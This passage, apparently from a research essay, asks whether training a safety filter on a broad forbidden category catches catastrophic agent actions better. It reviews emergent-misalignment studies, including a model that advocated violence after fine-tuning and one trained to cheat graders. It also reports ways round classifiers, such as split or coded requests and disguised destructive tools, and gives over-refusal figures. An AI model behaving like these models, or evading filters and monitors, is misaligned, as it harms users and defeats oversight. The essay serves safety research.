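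Armstrong also describes how to detect which features no longer occur together. Suppose a system learns to classify images of two stacked digits, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the system could also classify every image by the upper left curve of either zero, or by hundreds of other details. Unlabeled new images can show which of these differences matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, the system needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark in which a system has to notice such a change and generate several possible interpretations of its reward.

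The file agent's designers could apply both candidate rules, "the agent created it" and "nobody else has worked on it", to a batch of unlabelled actions from the new document system. If the rules disagree on many of them, the concept has splintered, and the filter can block those actions until the designers choose a rule. This resembles training several heads that disagree, except that the correct labels may not exist until somebody decides on them. The comparison also requires features that distinguish the rules. For example, the filter can't separate these two without a record of who edited each document.

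Armstrong says that no theory shows extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that toy examples of both are easy to construct. Extrapolation fails when there are too many possible extensions and a wrong choice would do too much harm. He considers its difficulty mainly an experimental question.

### Training that spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects that the training data never mentioned. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

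The effect matters for S because it suggests that a few narrow examples can change a model's behavior across a wide category. If training on insecure code can make a model generally harmful, training it to avoid a few forbidden file operations might make it generally careful. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, drew a similarly hopeful conclusion.

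Domingues and colleagues measured how far the effect spreads. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They then tested eight kinds of behavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. If a behavior appeared in a share r of answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift was

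(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer now shows the behavior.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The controls hardly shifted. The shift also varied widely between behaviors. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425. If a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers on these tests before fine-tuning, that shift would raise the figure to 77%. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, no model's shift exceeded 0.176.

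The extreme results may partly reflect other causes. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method may barely have affected Qwen3.8-27B, because it changed the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

The measured effect depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Most studies ask a short list of open-ended questions, often the eight from the original work, and report one overall rate. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate reflected the total amount of change reasonably well but was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with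 identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. They also cite earlier work in which scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially.

The training data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and another round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. A team that stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that it had given the model a lasting aversion to bad advice.

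Other evidence suggests that the wide change is hard to avoid once the narrow training works. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment on unrelated questions usually grew as the loss on the training data fell. They trained one model on risky financial advice under five learning-rate schedules. Among runs that had learned the advice equally well, no schedule made the model behave much better on unrelated questions. They also cite a study by Soligo and others, which found that a model learns to be harmful everywhere more easily than it learns to be harmful on a single subject.

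This resembles the central claim about S, since the wider behavior was easier to learn than the narrower one. However, the wider category was apparently already simple in the models' representation, and nobody chose it for its simplicity. The category "files that the agent did not create" may not be simple in that representation.

Removing a wide aversion may also be easier than installing one. The models in these experiments had already had safety training, and Zhang and colleagues note that further fine-tuning may partly erase its effects. Some of their data support this. When they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. If good chemistry answers can cause broad misalignment, part of the spread probably comes from forgetting safety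 training rather than learning a wide category.

The effects of training can also spread widely in one setting and hardly at all in another. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on flawed environments that rewarded cheating (80 of them, according to Xataka). The model went on to hack and cheat in many other graded tasks. But when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the regular model did. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

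An aversion could have the same limits. An agent might refuse to delete other people's files whenever it sees signs of a test, but delete them during ordinary work. Designers would then have to test the agent both with and without a visible grader.

Even a general aversion might be too weak. Suppose training could instill an aversion that removed 56.5% of the remaining misses, matching the largest average shift that Domingues and colleagues measured. A miss rate of 10% would then fall to about 4.4%, a useful reduction but still far too high a rate for catastrophic actions.

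None of these experiments taught a model to avoid a few forbidden actions and then measured whether it avoided the rest of a wider class. For the file agent, researchers could train one model to refuse to delete photographs it did not create, and train a control model on the same prompts with answers of the same length but no refusals. They would then compare how often each model overwrites spreadsheets, cancels rented disks and deletes encryption keys. The spreadsheet results would show whether the aversion spreads to the rest of S, and the disk and key results would show whether it also reaches the catastrophic actions outside S.

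## What trained safety classifiers show

Story generators, chatbots and coding agents already use filters, many of which block far more than the harm their designers want to stop. This alone doesn't show that a broad category is easier to learn. A filter may block too much because its designers set a low threshold, or because it can't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. To test the claim about S, researchers would have to train one filter on a broad category and another on the exact one, using the same amount of data, and test both on the same catastrophic cases.

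### A filter for injuries in stories

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried to build a text filter that almost never failed. They counted any new injury to a person or animal in a story as a "catastrophe." A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A small classifier then scored the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. If the score was too high, the language model tried again, up to 100 times.

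Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. They then set a very low threshold, so that the filter blocked any sentence scoring above about 0.2%. At this setting, the first version of the filter blocked 25.5% of harmless sentences, or about ten harmless sentences for every injurious one. Filtering hardly reduced the quality of the stories. People who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

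The filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%. In a test of 100,033 random passages, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. With so few misses, the estimated miss rate is rough, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.26%.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained later versions on passages written to fool the filter. Contractors wrote some by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those, and contractors then rewrote other injurious passages with a tool that suggested words to lower the score. This adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary passages, where the final version also missed 2 of 2,447. It did make the filter harder to attack, as contractors using the tool took about twice as long to fool the final version as the first.

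Most of the remaining failures described injuries indirectly. In one, a character says she won't die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." This implies that Alex died, which counted as an injury, but three of the four versions of the filter let it through. In a passage that a contractor wrote to fool the filter, the only sign of a wound is that a man's trousers darken from the inside.

The experiment tested a low threshold, since the labels were always about injuries. Ziegler and colleagues widened the category only slightly, by training the classifier to treat passages marked "Unsure" as injurious, and they didn't train a second classifier without this change. A broader label, such as "any passage about death, illness or fighting", might have caught the remark about Alex.

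The low threshold also did little harm because the generator could write another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues warn that it may do more harm in other tasks. If a filter stops an agent from deleting a folder that the user wants gone, the agent may have no acceptable alternative.

### Two-stage filters

Several companies now pick out suspicious cases with a first stage that uses little compute, then judge them with a second stage that uses more. In the system described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a broad topic, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

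The topic classifier resembles a filter for S, but the system doesn't forbid everything in S. It blocks a response only if both stages flag it, so it can't catch more harmful responses than the reasoning model would by checking everything. Suppose the topic classifier sends 99% of harmful responses to the reasoning model, which blocks 90% of those. The system then blocks 89.1% of harmful responses. Screening for the broad category first saves computation, but the share of harmful responses that the system misses still depends on how well the reasoning model has learned the narrow category.

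OpenAI describes its test of the monitor as end-to-end, so this doesn't separately measure how many harmful conversations the topic classifier misses. The test used borderline cases from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators and synthetic examples, and experts checked them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from these along with a large pool of harmless text. This method suits a broad category well because designers can widen the ban by adding an entry to the list, without waiting for real examples.

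It also lets designers specify what the ban should leave out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the original system's successors, reports that the original still refused 0.38% of real traffic. The paper also found that attackers could get past the original by splitting a harmful request into pieces or by having the model answer in coded language. Banning a broader topic might not have helped, since these disguises can hide the topic as well as the harm.

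The researchers first replaced the original system, which classified the prompt and the answer separately, with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They then added a first stage that flags about 10% of traffic for closer inspection. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations and flags about 5.5%.

To test these systems, people searched for a single attack method that would work on eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many methods got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

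| System | Attempts | Successful methods | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

(The earlier design here is a newer implementation of the original, with fewer refusals.)

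The final system had the lowest measured rate, but that rate is based on only one success. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, above the rate measured for the earlier design.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe alone on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract harmful information. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. About 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe didn't flag. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so it seems to have learned something closer to "science that sounds dangerous", even though it was trained on the narrow category.

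Unlike OpenAI's topic classifier, both stages of this system detect harmful exchanges. The first stage flags more exchanges than the second because of its threshold. Neither company reports how its system would perform with the other's first stage.

### Broad bans for some users

OpenAI sometimes forbids a broad category of requests outright. It trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses. For accounts OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer. Biology has a similar setting.

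Researchers could compare two targets within one model by sending Astra the same severely harmful requests with the wider boundary on and off. For biology, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.977 with the wider boundary, but doesn't give a separate score for the most severe requests. With the normal boundary, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, compared with 94.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also improved its training against jailbreaks, so the difference may not be due to a change of category.

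The card does show how much useful work a broad ban can block. Under the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw. It completed 92% under the looser settings that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Defenders use such programs to decide which flaws to fix first. To allow this work, OpenAI checks who users are and relaxes the ban for those it trusts, which a filter can't do if its only input is the request.

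When harm depends on the model's answer, a filter that sees only the prompt cannot identify exactly which exchanges will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that such a filter has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model. Because it lacks information about the answer, it blocks a superset of the harmful exchanges, even if its designers wanted to forbid only those.

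### Filters on coding agents

The two stages of Claude Code's filter forbid the same category of actions. Only the final instruction differs between them, which changes how cautious they are and how much they reason. Anthropic tested the filter on the 52 real dangerous actions described earlier and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere, many of them disguised. The first stage missed 1.8% of the synthetic attempts, and the full system missed 5.7%. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own staff.

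Anthropic also tried a version that received the agent's commands but not the user's messages. Because its input didn't show whether the user had given permission, its target was in effect broader and included dangerous actions the user had asked for. This version had the lowest miss rate of those the company describes, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

This test comes closer than the others to comparing a broad target with an exact one. Most of the full filter's misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent, so removing the question of consent may well have prevented some of them. But Anthropic gives no figures for this version, which also changed what the filter could see, so the category was not the only difference. The filter was also following written instructions, so the test provides little evidence about how many examples a trained filter would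 need.

By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped making one kind of action depend on user consent. It says the filter is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic doesn't report how this rule alone changed the number of misses.

Other improvements gave the filter more information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the filter more details about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated filter caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell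 from 12% to 7%.

In a separate study, researchers replaced one ordinary approval request for each of 1,053 paid testers with a command they had chosen because it was clearly dangerous. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the filter blocked 89% but still allowed 11%.

Results are much worse when the user's instructions are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios based on four tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of a project or canceling a job. A language model, with some human checking, judged 142 of the agent's 253 actions dangerous and 111 safe. The filter let through 115 of the dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the safe ones. These numbers come from a secondary account, and they don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work because the scenarios were chosen to be ambiguous.

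Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones among them (70.3%). Simple rules allowed the other 51 missed actions before they could reach the classifier. Those rules allow edits inside the project and tools that can't change anything, so most of the 51 were probably edits. The designers had treated all such edits as safe, which was too broad for these tasks.

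### When the danger isn't in the text

As with the cleanup that followed junctions into live files, the text of a command may not show what the command will do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name deletes or overwrites an important file. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a filter that reads only the request and command can't tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues also built Caper, a filter that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or undo it.

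| Filter | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

(Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a language model from OpenAI as its classifier and one from Z.ai as the agent, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's own setup.)

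When Caper's model was given only the conversation, it blocked most commands that ran an unfamiliar tool. This broad ban was effective, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Giving the model the commands' actual effects reduced harm further and removed nearly all the false alarms. Predicted effects led to slightly less harm than actual ones, but the difference was only 4 tasks out of 102.

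On a second set of 682 tasks, where the harms ranged from leaked passwords to deleted databases, 19.7% ended in harm without any filter, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode used a different agent program, which may account for part of the difference. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm.

For the file agent, these results suggest that showing the filter what a command does may help more than widening the forbidden category. But they aren't evidence against S. With a report of changed files, a short program could also check whether a command deleted or overwrote a file the agent did not create, even when a script hides the deletion. Wu and colleagues didn't test such a rule, which might have caught most of their hidden deletions and overwrites but would also have blocked any safe twin that updated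 an existing file.

Running a command in advance also has limits. A tool can behave differently when it detects an isolated environment, and undoing changes on a local disk doesn't recall a message or restore a rented server. Wu and colleagues therefore block network access during the trial run and tell the model about any connections the command attempted.

### Where models refuse too much and too little

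Over-refusal benchmarks measure false alarms by asking harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest (2023) was an early example, and later benchmarks pair the harmless questions with harmful ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these benchmarks. Among the 32 models OR-Bench tested, those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. FalseReject found that training models to reason about such requests could reduce false alarms without making the models less safe.

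BioTIER has 542 biology questions in three groups. The catastrophic group has 249 questions on a few of the most dangerous topics. Another 149 questions concern dual-use research, and the remaining 144 are harmless, though many are close to the boundary. The catastrophic and dual-use groups together form a coarse superset of the catastrophic group. Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times and counted how often the models gave the information requested, without judging whether it was accurate.

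Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, refusing 96.4% of the questions in the first two groups and answering only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its false alarms clustered in topics close to the boundary, so it had learned a region somewhat wider than the intended one. If a wider region always covered everything inside it, the model would have made the fewest mistakes on the most dangerous questions.

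One topic in the catastrophic group accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions that each of the four most cautious models answered but should have refused. The numbers are small, since Sonnet 4.6 wrongly answered only about 14 questions, about six of them on this topic. But most of the other models showed the same gap between this topic and the rest, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Marshall and colleagues don't name the topic, for safety reasons.

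The learned region can therefore extend too far at its edge and still have a hole in the middle, which extra caution might not fill. Marshall and colleagues found that the more cautious models tended to refuse nearly all the questions that less cautious ones refused, plus some others. We would expect roughly this pattern if the models shared a ranking of questions by apparent danger and differed mainly in where they set the threshold. If so, the missed topic ranks low for most of them, and lowering the threshold would block many harmless questions before it blocked this topic. Several models, including two versions of Grok, did not fit the pattern.

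Misses can fall without a rise in false alarms. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A filter outside the model produced almost all of the July refusals and none of the May ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous questions, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the share of harmless questions answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

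### A comparison that would test the claim

None of these studies trained one filter on a broad category and another on the exact category, with equal data, and then tested both on the same catastrophic actions. They vary the threshold, the information a filter receives, the amount of reasoning or the whole model. Some change the category, but they also change something else or don't report which catastrophic actions the filters missed.

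The comparison would be practical in a simulated office, where the researchers would decide which files have backups and so could label C exactly.

1. Generate one log of actions by file agents, with far more catastrophes than usual, and label every action twice, once for C and once for S.
2. Train two copies of the same model on the same log, one on each set of labels. Show both copies only what a real filter would see, and leave out the record of which files the agent created, because a program with that record could apply S without any training.
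3. Run both filters on ordinary work and adjust their thresholds until each blocks the same share of harmless actions, such as 1%. Harmless actions in S count as false alarms for both.
4. Test both on the same new catastrophes, and report separately on those inside S and those outside it, such as deleted encryption keys.
5. Repeat with logs of different lengths and several training runs for each.

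Matching the two filters' false-alarm rates gives the exact filter a low threshold too. If it then misses as few catastrophes as the broad filter, the broad labels have no benefit beyond what a lower threshold provides. If the broad filter does better when trained on short logs but the difference disappears with long ones, the broad labels reduce the number of examples needed but don't make the final filter more reliable.

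The test requires many examples of catastrophic actions. If one filter misses 5% of them and the other misses 2%, researchers need nearly 600 examples per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both filters on the same examples would usually reduce that number, but Anthropic's 52 real actions would still be too few.

Some of the new catastrophes should involve kinds of file, tools and wordings that never appeared in the log, since S is supposed to help most with unfamiliar cases. For each catastrophic deletion, the researchers could add a twin in which a backup exists, as Wu and colleagues did with harmless tools, so that the twin belongs to S but not to C. If the exact filter classifies both versions the same way, it hasn't learned the distinction it was trained to make. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with reports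 of observed effects and a list of backups, to test whether S still has an advantage when the filter's input shows what makes an action catastrophic.

"Equal data" can mean either the same actions or the same labeling budget. The procedure above gives both filters the same actions. Outside a simulator, labels for S are much cheaper than labels for C, so with equal budgets the broad filter would learn from a much longer log. Researchers should report both comparisons, because the broad filter's advantage might come only from its cheaper labels.

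If researchers collect forbidden examples one by one, the broad filter is at a disadvantage. Suppose both filters learn from 200 forbidden questions drawn in the same proportions as BioTIER's. The exact filter trains on 200 catastrophic questions, while the broad one trains on about 125, plus 75 on dual-use research. Researchers could check whether the dual-use questions make up for the smaller number of catastrophic ones by leaving one catastrophic topic out of training at a time and testing both filters on it. The topic that most models missed would be an obvious one to leave out, though BioTIER is small and researchers would probably need to write more questions.

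Companies with two-stage filters could run a cheaper test. They would train a topic classifier and a harm classifier of the same size on the same conversations, and set each to pass 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Then they would count the known harmful conversations, including disguised ones, that each classifier fails to pass on.
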